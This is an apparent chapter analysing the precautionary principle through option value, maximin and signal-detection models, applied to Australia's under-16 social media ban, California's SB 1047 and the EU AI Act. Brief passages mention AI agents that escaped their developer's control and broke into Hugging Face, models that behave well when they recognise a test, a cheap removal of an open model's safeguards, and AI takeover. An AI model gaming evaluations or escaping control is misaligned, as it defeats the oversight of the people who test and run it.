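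The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the Rio version but rejects the stronger ones. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he discusses a proposal to tighten the US limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from six to more than 100 lives a year. But costly regulation makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. Disputed estimates attribute one death to every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost, so the stricter limit might itself have caused 4 to 29 deaths a year. A rule against ever risking lives would therefore forbid both the old limit and the new one.

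Sunstein (2006) proposed two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should give it extra weight even if nobody can estimate its probability. The first principle comes from the economics of investment, and the second from a philosophical argument about worst cases.

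### What it means to buy an option

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of an investor who buys land containing gold that would currently cost more to mine than it is worth. If mining becomes cheaper, the investor can dig, and if it doesn't, the investor loses only the price of the land. A regulator keeps an option open by accepting a burden now, such as a delay or a safety test, so that it can prevent a harm later.

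Sunstein admits that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, since someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis can never spend it working. He therefore separates the loss of an option from the loss of something with no real substitute, such as a species. Option value is a guide to how much to pay for flexibility, but the uniqueness of a species doesn't point to any particular sum. It is still a reason to doubt that money can measure the loss, as with the photo album in Shavell's fire.

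The first principle builds on *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, in which Arrow and Fisher (1974) concluded that when an activity might irreversibly damage the environment, an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the reasoning with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows roughly what the crops would be worth, but not what the forest's plants and animals would be. If it waits, it can still clear the forest later, but it can't undo the clearing.

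An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing a forest now with preserving it forever, and leaves out the option of deciding later. Including that option makes clearing the forest now harder to justify. This holds even if nobody dislikes risk, because waiting can produce a better result on average.

### A worked example

Suppose a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. It has a 10% chance of being harmful, and people learn whether it is harmful at the end of the first period, even if they have not used it.

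If the technology is harmful, each period of use causes a loss of 75, and the harm stops when people withdraw it. Starting now brings 10 in the first period, minus an expected loss of 7.5 (a 10% chance of losing 75), which leaves 2.5. In the second period, people keep the technology only if it is safe, so they have a 90% chance of gaining 10, worth 9 on average. The total is 11.5. Waiting brings nothing in the first period and 9 in the second, so starting now is better.

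Now suppose that any use of a harmful technology, however brief, causes a harm of 150 that nobody can stop. Withdrawing it would no longer help, so people who have started keep using it and receive 20 in benefits. With a 10% chance of losing 150, they gain 5 on average. People who wait start only if the technology is safe, so waiting is still worth 9 and is now the better choice.

Finally, suppose that the harm still can't be stopped but people learn nothing by waiting. In the second period, they would weigh a benefit of 10 against an average harm of 15, so they would never start. Waiting is therefore worth nothing, and starting now is again the better choice.

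| Assumption about the harm | Start now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops when people withdraw the technology | (10 − 7.5) + 9 = 11.5 | 0 + 9 = 9 | Start |
| Nobody can stop it, and waiting reveals the danger | 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 | 0 + 9 = 9 | Wait |
| Nobody can stop it, and waiting reveals nothing | 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Start |

Waiting is worthwhile only when nobody can stop the harm and people can learn something by waiting. Using the technology in both periods causes a total harm of 150 in every case, so the size of the harm does not explain why the answers differ.

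In the second case, the option to wait is worth 4, because waiting is worth 9 and the best decision without that option is worth 5. A government could spend anything less than 4 on tests during the first period and still come out ahead. Waiting also beats a permanent ban, which would be worth nothing. Option value therefore counts against banning a technology forever as well as against rushing into it, if there is a real chance that it will prove safe.

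Waiting is the better choice only if tests during the first period are fairly reliable. With these numbers, they must detect at least 71% of harmful technologies. If they detected only half, waiting would be worth 2, and it would be better to start.

Few economists have measured option value for real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary considerations, such as how much the forests benefit people in other countries. AI may be similar, because people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% will reach different conclusions from people who put it at 0.01%, whatever they think about the value of waiting.

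### When better science is a reason to do less now

The prospect of learning more does not always favour caution, as Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) showed in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. They compared two economies that use the same possibly toxic product. The damage depends on total use over time, as with asbestos or carbon dioxide. Both economies face the same risk, but people in only one of them expect science to reveal more about it.

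The economy that expects to learn has a reason to put off sacrifices, because it will later know how large they need to be. It also has a reason to start early, because bad news could force it to make very large cuts all at once. The second reason wins only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence measures how much more people save when their future income becomes riskier. If v(c) is the satisfaction people get from consumption c, and each prime mark stands for one step of differentiation, the condition is:

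−v‴(c) / v″(c) > 2 × [−v″(c) / v′(c)]

Economists often use a formula for v(c) in which a single number, γ, measures aversion to risk. The left side of the condition then becomes (γ + 1)/c and the right side 2γ/c, so the condition holds only if γ is less than 1. Someone with a γ of exactly 1 would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled or halved their consumption. In this model, the prospect of learning favours early prevention only if people would welcome that bet. Economists often assume that people are more cautious, with a γ above 1, which makes the prospect of learning a reason to do less now.

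Gollier and colleagues call their conditions restrictive but plausible. Economists have long used option value to support the common view that flexibility is worth more when the future is more uncertain (Gollier and Treich, *Option Value and Precaution*, 2012). The toxic product adds a second consideration, because using it today also increases the damage people may face later.

The worked example fits an irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous AI model's weights. The model of toxic exposure is a better fit for diffuse harms that grow with use, such as those from social media or reliance on AI. The economic case for precaution is therefore clearer for irreversible steps than for harms that accumulate slowly.

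The case for precaution is stronger if slowly accumulating harm has a tipping point. Guillouet and Martimort (2020), in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, modeled an activity that causes an irreversible catastrophe once it passes an unknown limit. If a catastrophe is unlikely early on, decision-makers in the model tend to expand the activity too quickly. A fixed restriction adopted at the start can prevent this and is optimal in that situation. Gradual disempowerment could have such a tipping point if people at some stage lost the ability to overrule AI systems.

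### Maximin and the worst case

Sunstein's second principle applies when nobody can estimate a probability like the 10% assumed in the worked example. The most cautious rule is then maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, maximin rules out starting now in all three cases, because the worst result of starting is −65 if people can stop the harm and −130 if they can't, while the worst result of holding back is zero. It therefore rules out starting even when the harm is reversible and starting is better on average.

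The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in his theory of justice, but he thought it was reasonable only in unusual situations. He named three conditions:

- People cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for public policy in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He imagines a choice between two options with unknown odds. With the first, you either get $100 or get shot. With the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that nobody can justify a precaution with an invented disaster.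 He thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that no single principle matches people's intuitions about such cases. It argues that practical caution, as in navigation, consists of many separate habits that can't be ranked from weak to strong.

Some economists object that maximin makes sense only for people with an unlimited fear of risk. Sunstein thinks they are wrong because they assume that the probabilities are known. He has more sympathy for the objection that regulators usually know something about the probabilities. If they can say that a probability lies between 1% and 5%, they can often compare costs and benefits across that range.

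Sunstein's main difficulty is with Rawls's second condition. If a precaution means giving up almost nothing, hardly anyone needs a principle to justify it, and if it means giving up a lot, the condition fails. He applies this to AI, where eliminating every worst case would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. A society that spent whatever it took on each of 20 possible catastrophes might have nothing left for a lesser danger that was 90% likely to happen.

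He still allows maximin when the worst case is far worse than the alternative and avoiding it requires giving up fairly little. Officials can often judge both conditions without knowing how likely the worst case is. He also remarks that the old examples of genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date, which should caution anyone applying the rule to a new technology.

A decision rule can also give bad outcomes extra weight without looking only at the worst one. Buchak, in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), argues that aversion to risk is a better reason for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities. In the third case of the worked example, people who start now get −130 at worst and have a 90% chance of doing 150 better than that. An ordinary average gives −130 + 0.9 × 150 = 5. One way to give the bad outcome more weight is to square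 the 90%, which gives −130 + 0.81 × 150 = −8.5. People who reason this way would refuse the technology even though the probability is known and they would learn nothing by waiting.

If Buchak is right, there is still a case for precaution about AI even when forecasters can estimate the probability of harm. But policymakers must decide how much extra weight to give bad outcomes. Squaring the probability is arbitrary, and reasonable people could give bad outcomes much more extra weight than that, or no extra weight.

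### Social media and AI under the two principles

Social media mostly resembles the first case in the example. A company can change a feed or delete an account on every phone at once. Regulators also learned much of what they know about platforms by watching people use them. If governments had banned Facebook in 2006 and waited, they would have learned little about how a network of billions of people behaves.

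However, the first case assumes that people withdraw a harmful technology once they learn of the harm. Facebook received warnings about Myanmar in 2014 and 2015 and still had too few Burmese-speaking reviewers in 2017. If people withdraw the technology only half the time, perhaps because it is profitable or because users can't easily leave, the value of starting now falls from 11.5 to about 8.3, below the 9 from waiting. Starting now is better than waiting only if the chance of withdrawal is above about 62%. A harm that society could stop but probably won't should therefore count partly as irreversible. This is a better argument for precaution on social media than the claim that its effects are permanent, but it supports measures such as Australia's ban for under-16s only if people would learn something by waiting.

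Under the second principle, the worst case in Myanmar was mass killing. Hiring enough Burmese-speaking reviewers to reduce that risk would have cost little by comparison. That precaution comes close to satisfying all three of Rawls's conditions. Banning Facebook from the country would not, because people there had much to gain from using it.

Whether AI calls for precaution depends on the activity. A developer that offers a chatbot through its own servers can correct or withdraw it, so for most everyday harms it is better to release the chatbot and watch it closely. Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities is harder to reverse, so the case for precaution is stronger. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from an open model that had cost Meta an estimated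 $5 million to train. The altered model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus.

Arbel and colleagues argue more broadly that, because nobody can be certain of AI's costs or benefits, governments should regulate the technology itself from the research stage, and not only its uses. Option value supports this for research that could itself do irreversible harm, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that harm can begin during testing. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify the same caution towards a system that sorts job applications. Such a system can do serious harm, but its owner can switch it off.

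It is harder to tell whether researchers would learn anything by waiting. During a delay, they could improve their tests, strengthen containment and study the models they already have, but they might learn much less about dangers that appear only in more capable models. If nobody does this work, the delay resembles the third case, where waiting gives up the benefits and gains nothing. Researchers would also learn less if their tests missed more than a few of the harmful models, which might happen if a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

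Although AI as a whole fails Rawls's second condition for the reason Sunstein gives, particular precautions can meet it. For example, isolating the computers a company uses to test its agents' hacking skills costs little compared with what AI might bring, and it reduces the chance of an outcome that almost nobody would accept. Maximin therefore supports such measures much more strongly than it supports stopping AI altogether.

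### When delay is irreversible too

Delay can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein's standard example is the "drug lag", in which cautious regulators protect people from badly tested medicines while other patients die waiting for good ones. If AI would speed up the discovery of treatments, pausing it would lead to deaths that are as irreversible as those from an AI accident. These deaths would be harder to notice, because nobody could identify which patients the missing treatments would have saved.

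Precaution about nuclear power may itself have contributed to irreversible harm. A country that avoids nuclear plants because of a possible disaster is likely to burn more coal, and some of the resulting greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover if warming turns out to be mild, but severe warming may be irreversible. Option value is therefore a reason both to delay spending and to cut emissions early, and someone has to compare the two.

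Delay may also permanently lose an opportunity, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. For a government or company, the most obvious such opportunity is a lead over rivals. Suppose a rival will use the technology in both periods whatever others do, and its use alone is enough to inflict the full harm of 150 on everybody. Starting now is still worth 5. Those who wait face the same average harm of 15 but gain only 10 in the second period, so they get −5. If everyone waited, each would get 9.

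This objection is persuasive against waiting alone, but it is also a reason to seek an agreement that everybody will wait. The objection assumes that a second user adds no harm. If each developer's model brings a separate risk, one that holds back still makes the world safer. What the rival would do with its lead also matters. A country that expects its rival to be more careless or to dominate others has more reason to hurry than a company that merely wants a larger market share.

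Supporters of precaution can answer the rest of the objection by pointing out that governments can end a delay that proves unnecessary, but nobody can end a takeover that removes governments from power. We lose a year's benefits if we delay for a year, but an existential catastrophe would also take away the benefits of every later year. This is a good argument for a temporary delay with a review date. It is a weaker argument for a restriction that is hard to repeal, because people blame officials more readily for accidents than for treatments that never appeared.

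The reply also can't settle every case, because the size of each loss still matters. Suppose a year's delay causes 100,000 deaths but reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would kall eight billion people. The delay saves lives on average if it reduces that chance by more than one in 80,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the delay would have to reduce its chance by more than 10 percentage points.

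In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is. They base this duty on the human right to life and on precaution, which they consider a general principle of international law. But patients who would benefit from faster medical research also have a right to life. The argument gives governments a reason not to ignore extinction, but it doesn't establish how much delay they should accept to prevent it.

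### Counting both kinds of mistake

Opponents of precaution often appeal to an "innovation principle", which European industry groups have promoted since 2013. In its weak form, the principle requires governments to fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. In its strongest form, which Kaivanto finds in a 2019 paper from ITIF, it holds that speculative fears should never hold back concrete benefits. He calls this a mirror image of the strictest precautionary principle. Each treats one kind of loss as something no amount of the other could outweigh, so their supporters cannot negotiate a trade-off.

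Kaivanto argues that the weak forms are compatible, because both require officials to consider the harm of stopping a good technology and the harm of allowing a bad one. He models the decision on signal detection, the theory of how an observer such as a radar operator should act on unclear evidence. The decision depends on the ratio between the expected harms of the two mistakes. Regulators should stop the technology if wrongly stopping it would do much less harm than wrongly allowing it, and allow it if wrongly stopping it would do much more. Between these extremes, they should wait and monitor.

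In the worked example with unstoppable harm, wrongly stopping the technology loses 20 in benefits, and there is a 90% chance that it is safe, so the expected loss from stopping it is 18. Wrongly allowing it causes a net loss of 130, with a 10% chance, so the expected loss from allowing it is 13. The ratio of the first expected loss to the second is about 1.4. If the available evidence can't distinguish safe technologies from harmful ones, Kaivanto's model has no middle range, and regulators should allow the technology whenever the ratio is above 1. Starting now is worth 5, the difference between 18 and 13. Better evidence creates a middle range in which waiting can be the best choice.

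The model could also explain why arguments about AI are so polarised. People who don't trust the experts act as if the evidence were uninformative. They rely instead on their own estimates of the two costs, so someone who puts the ratio at 0.9 will want to stop a technology that someone who puts it at 1.1 will want to allow.

To stay within the middle range, Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, which are trials limited in time and in the number of people they affect. A hospital might use an AI system on one ward for six months under supervision. The limits reduce the harm a mistake can do while the regulator learns. A sandbox suits a technology whose harm grows with the number of users, so it is a good way to test a new social media feature. It is less suitable for a general-purpose model that could copy itself or attack other computers, because one failure could spread beyond even a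 small trial.

Kaivanto reconciles the two principles by treating both as ways of counting all the costs, but then neither adds much to a careful cost-benefit analysis. Their main value may be as reminders of costs that officials tend to overlook. Officials need to hear about lost benefits after an accident, and about harms nobody has yet measured when industry is impatient.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

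If precaution depends on multiplying probabilities by losses, a large enough loss can justify almost anything. Suppose someone says that humanity could have 10 quadrillion descendants, and that a policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them all. On average, the policy saves 10,000 lives, so it seems better than a hospital programme that is certain to save 9,000. If anyone objects, the policy's defender can claim a larger number of descendants. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and most people regard it as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

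Gardiner would dismiss such a threat as unrealistic. This seems sensible, but he has to set a threshold for what counts as realistic, and many separate dangers just below it could add up to a serious one. Another answer is that delay also has a tiny chance of leading to disaster, for example by leaving humanity without the AI system that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. These possibilities don't necessarily cancel out, but nobody can estimate either well enough to know which is larger.

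Option value is a weaker argument for precaution against very unlikely harms than it first appears. With a one-in-a-million chance of unstoppable harm, the worked example would favour waiting only if the harm exceeded about 10 million, or a million times the benefit of one period. Waiting would also have to reveal the danger. Suppose a test catches every harmful technology but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If one technology in ten is harmful, more than nine out of ten warnings are correct, but if one in a million is harmful, there are about 10,000 false alarms for every correct warning. In the second case, regulators would either give up many useful technologies by acting on every warning or gain nothing from the test by ignoring them.

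Many people who fear an AI catastrophe don't think its probability is tiny. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which over a third agreed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The question was about what could happen, so the answers don't show how likely it is. But even a 1% chance of human extinction would mean an expected loss of 80 million lives among people alive today, which would justify expensive precautions without counting distant descendants. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion would expect a loss of eight lives, and would be right to ask for much stronger evidence before accepting a delay that could cause thousands of deaths.

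## Australia's under-16 ban: precaution applied to social media

Australia has taken precautions against harms that are common and usually small. Since December 10, 2025, the main social media services have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. Parliament passed the law while researchers still disagreed about how much social media harms children, so the law is a good test of the claim that platforms never warranted precaution.

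### What the law requires

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, considers that the law covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. The criteria in eSafety's *Social media age restrictions* include letting users interact and post material. In March 2026 the government added a condition about design features, such as a feed that recommends posts.

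Online games and standalone messaging apps are exempt. eSafety (2025) told services including WhatsApp, Discord, Roblox and YouTube Kids that the law did not apply to them. Children can still watch public videos without an account, and neither they nor their parents face a penalty if a child evades the ban.

The law doesn't tell platforms how to check ages. The bill left that to guidelines from eSafety, the regulator, according to Fraser and Griffiths's briefing for Parliament, *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*. eSafety expects platforms to find and close accounts held by under-16s, stop them from opening new ones, and let people report underage users and appeal against mistakes. Its *Key steps on the journey to a social media minimum age* adds that a platform can't rely only on the age a user types in. But Information Age reported that the guidelines set no standard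 of accuracy and don't require platforms to recheck every user's age.

To win a penalty, eSafety has to convince a court that a platform did not take reasonable steps. The court would consider which steps were available, how well they worked, what they cost and which ones the platform took. This test resembles the standard of care in the tugboat case.

In July 2026 the maximum fine was A$54.6 million (about US$38 million), which Meta earns in less than two hours. The government had announced in June that it would double the original maximum of A$49.5 million (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). A Senate committee backed higher penalties in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026).

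### Millions of accounts removed, but little change in use

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and had blocked more than 300,000 others by March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). Meta (2026) reported removing over 750,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram by the end of June, and in December it said the ban had affected 1.5 million teenagers' accounts in its first year (iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*).

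These totals are a poor guide to how many children left social media. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, many of them had several accounts, and some of the closed accounts were already inactive.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed children aged 10 to 15 and their parents before the ban and again about three months after it began. The share of children with an account on a restricted service fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. According to a later eSafety statement, the share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%.

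An earlier survey of 898 parents found a larger fall in the share of children with accounts, from 49.7% to 31.3%. That may be partly because it included younger children, but some parents may also have been wrong about whether their child had an account. In the later survey, the share of parents who did not know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

Most children who kept their accounts did so easily. Half of them told eSafety that the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had guessed their age wrongly. Over a third had listed their age as 16 or above. In March, eSafety also criticised platforms that let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

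Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, an independent BMJ study of 408 teenagers. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms three months after the ban began. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and up to 29% used someone else's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026).

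Barnes and colleagues also compared teenagers just below and just above the age of 16. If the ban worked well, daily use should jump at that age, but they found no clear evidence of a jump. But they chose their sample size to detect a difference of 45 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

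The law is meant to prevent harm, but it still depends on punishing companies afterwards. In March, eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year. In late October, the government was still preparing to sue the platforms' owners, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within days, Meta also faced a class action over alleged harm to Australian children (de Guzman, 2026, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*).

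Other governments are pursuing age limits without waiting for better results. Britain announced in June 2026 that it would introduce a similar limit with additional restrictions, and France's National Assembly has passed a limit of 15. Barnes and colleagues list Slovenia, Poland, Spain, Denmark and Malaysia among the countries considering such laws, and Xinhua adds Greece, Norway and Türkiye. The United States has moved more slowly, according to WTOP News' *The US lags other countries in social media restrictions for kids* (2026).

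### Acting before the evidence was settled

The government began its case with the number of children who had encountered something harmful online. In a study it commissioned, 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media, and about 70% of them had seen harmful content. About 14% had experienced grooming behaviour, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal. These figures don't measure how much lasting damage the experiences did or show how many of them a ban would prevent. Children can also meet bullies and groomers in the games and messaging apps that the law exempts.

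Researchers disagree because most of the evidence is correlational. Teenagers who use social media heavily tend to have somewhat worse mental health, but unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online. Bilston, Brown and colleagues note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (2026) that broad reviews have found only small associations. Some researchers consider these too weak to justify a ban, while others argue that a small effect on millions of children adds up to a lot of harm.

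Ministers asked the public to accept the ban before that dispute was settled. The government compared the ban with minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026), and eSafety's commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, compared it with the introduction of seat belts. Both comparisons are good answers to the complaint that some people will break the rule, but weaker answers to doubts about the evidence, because researchers know much more about what alcohol and car crashes do to the body than about the effects of social media.

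The communications minister, Anika Wells, made a different argument when she defended the law in November 2026, citing a child's right "to be free from harm" (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). If children have such a right, a government doesn't need to prove that the average child suffers badly before it acts. But children also have rights to speak and to find information, so this right alone doesn't determine how far the government should go.

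Barnes and colleagues describe the recent laws as consistent with precaution in public health. They cite a report from the US Surgeon General's office that found too little evidence to tell whether social media was safe enough for children. A medicines regulator would treat that as a reason to withhold approval. Governments had treated the same uncertainty about social media as a reason not to restrict it, and Australia reversed that presumption for under-16s.

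### How much the ban can teach

The ban covers only people under 16, and a government can repeal it. The law requires an independent review to begin within two years of the ban taking effect, and eSafety is following more than 4,000 children and families. The ban therefore resembles accepting a restriction now for its option value, since Australia can keep, change or drop it after the review.

Other researchers are using the ban as a natural experiment. In *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) plan to survey teenagers four times to see how the restrictions affect their mental health and thinking. Such research could also show whether 16 is the right age. A study that followed about 1,200 Melbourne children from the age of eight or nine found that the link between social media and poor mental health was strongest among girls aged 12 and 13. Susan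 Sawyer, one of the researchers on that study, suggested considering a lower age limit, according to EducationHQ.

A nationwide ban can also show what happens when a whole group leaves social media together, which an experiment on individuals cannot. A girl who gives up Instagram alone may lose touch with friends who stay, but if her whole class leaves, they can arrange to meet some other way. One early sign of such a change is that the share of children who told eSafety that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%.

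But researchers can't learn much about life without social media if most children are still using it. Suppose that giving it up improved a child's score on a wellbeing scale by a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect. A fall of 4.4 percentage points in use would then raise the average score by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. Detecting that reliably would require two groups of about 200,000 children each. If the ban had cut use by half, about 2,100 in each group would be enough. Researchers could instead compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them, but the two groups probably differ in other ways, such as how closely their parents supervise them.

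Weak enforcement has therefore made the ban less useful as an experiment, as well as less protective. If a review that begins in late 2027 finds no improvement in mental health, reviewers might be unable to tell whether social media does little harm or the ban did little to reduce its use.

### What the ban costs

Weak enforcement has also limited the ban's downsides so far. About 65% of children in eSafety's survey believed the restrictions had not affected them. Among the rest, some found it harder to communicate or felt less connected, while others reported better relationships and less pressure to be online.

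Averages can hide a serious loss for a few children. A gay teenager in a small town, or one with a rare illness, may have nobody nearby who understands, and online friends may be their main support. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude that the evidence does not support a simple link between screen time and harm. The risk depends more on how vulnerable a teenager is and what they see. If this is right, a rule based only on age will take accounts away from some of the teenagers who benefit most.

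The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney rights group, argues that the ban breaches the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. Reddit brought a second case, which also raises privacy, and the High Court heard both in November 2026. The ban affects adults' privacy too, because platforms can't identify children without making some judgment about everyone's age. Platforms can't rely solely on government identity documents, but a leak of any sensitive record would be hard to undo. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had used to review appeals about age.

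Repealing the ban would let younger teenagers open accounts, but it would not give older ones back the years they spent under it. Noah Jones was a 15-year-old plaintiff when the Digital Freedom Project filed its case, and by the time the High Court heard it he had turned 16 and could open an account. Similarly, a government without a ban could introduce one to protect younger children, but this would not undo harm that social media had already done to a 13-year-old.

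### Whether Australia sets a precedent for AI

Sceptics can reasonably call the ban a political response to worried parents. The government introduced the bill in November 2024, and Parliament passed it that month with only a short public consultation. About two thirds of parents supported the restrictions. If the government had mainly wanted information, it could have started with one age group and compared it with the next. The ban also came nearly two decades after Facebook opened to the public, and by then most older children already used social media. On this view, the ban shows that a popular law can pass on weak evidence, and AI rules should not be modelled on it.

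The speed and the missing comparison group are serious faults, but the ban is still precautionary despite coming late, because the usual definition depends on whether the science is uncertain, and it still was. The ban also comes early for each new group of children. A child who was nine in 2025 could reach 16 without ever having had an account, though such compliance is currently unusual.

A better reason to doubt the precedent is that the ban can partly fail and still help. If a fifth of children stay off social media, they may benefit, and the government can improve the age checks next year. A rule against releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might fail completely if one developer ignored it. However, Australia has to influence the habits of about two million children, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, so regulators could watch each company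 much more closely.

The Australian case suggests that harms short of catastrophe can also justify precaution. Ministers relied on the youth of the users, the number of children exposed and the difficulty families have in acting alone, and did not claim that social media might cause a catastrophe. These are grounds for precaution, as irreversibility is, though a government's decision to act on them doesn't prove that the decision was right.

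Australia has since applied similar reasoning more widely. On November 25, 2026, Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires technology companies to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens and sets fines of up to 5% of global revenue. It covers AI chatbots as well as apps and games (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Parliament that the dangers "were unforeseen when the digital world was young". The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the Act authoritarian and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

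## Stopping or slowing AI before harm occurs, and the case for resilience instead

Three months before Australia's Parliament passed its ban, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a precautionary AI bill. It would have required developers to take safety measures before training or releasing their largest models, and let the state go to court before anyone suffered harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

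### The bill California rejected

California's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered versions that someone else had spent at least $10 million modifying.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

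The shutdown duty applied only to models that a company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It therefore did not cover copies of open-weight models on other people's computers.

An off switch probably would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI didn't know its agents were out of control. The duty to test before release would not have applied yet either, because the bill exempted models used only for training or evaluation. The safety plan would have applied, so the state could at least have asked whether it covered containment.

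Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop a violation that had hurt nobody, but fines for safety violations required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. An earlier version allowed fines for careless practices alone, but legislators narrowed it in August 2024, partly at the request of the AI company Anthropic. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, that would be $100 million, 100 times SB 53's limit.

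In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

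The first objection implies that the bill covered too little, and the second that it covered too much. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered the second by arguing that limits on how people use a dangerous system can't be enforced once the system exists. His argument is persuasive for a model that could help design a virus, but not for one that sorts job applications, because the employer using it is easy to identify and fine. Newsom seems to have accepted a size threshold in the end, since SB 53 uses the same 10^26 operations, though it requires much less of the developers above that threshold.

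After the break-in, Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have kept the original (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Eight of California's representatives in Congress had intervened against the state bill in 2024, an unusual step, and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi had also opposed it. Wiener won the election to succeed her in November 2026, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

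### The European power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act already contains a power like the one California rejected. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risk includes harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely, so it can cover harm that builds up slowly, which SB 53 leaves out.

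These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Where necessary, it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request.

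The Commission does not have to convince a judge first. A company that disagrees has to go to court afterwards.

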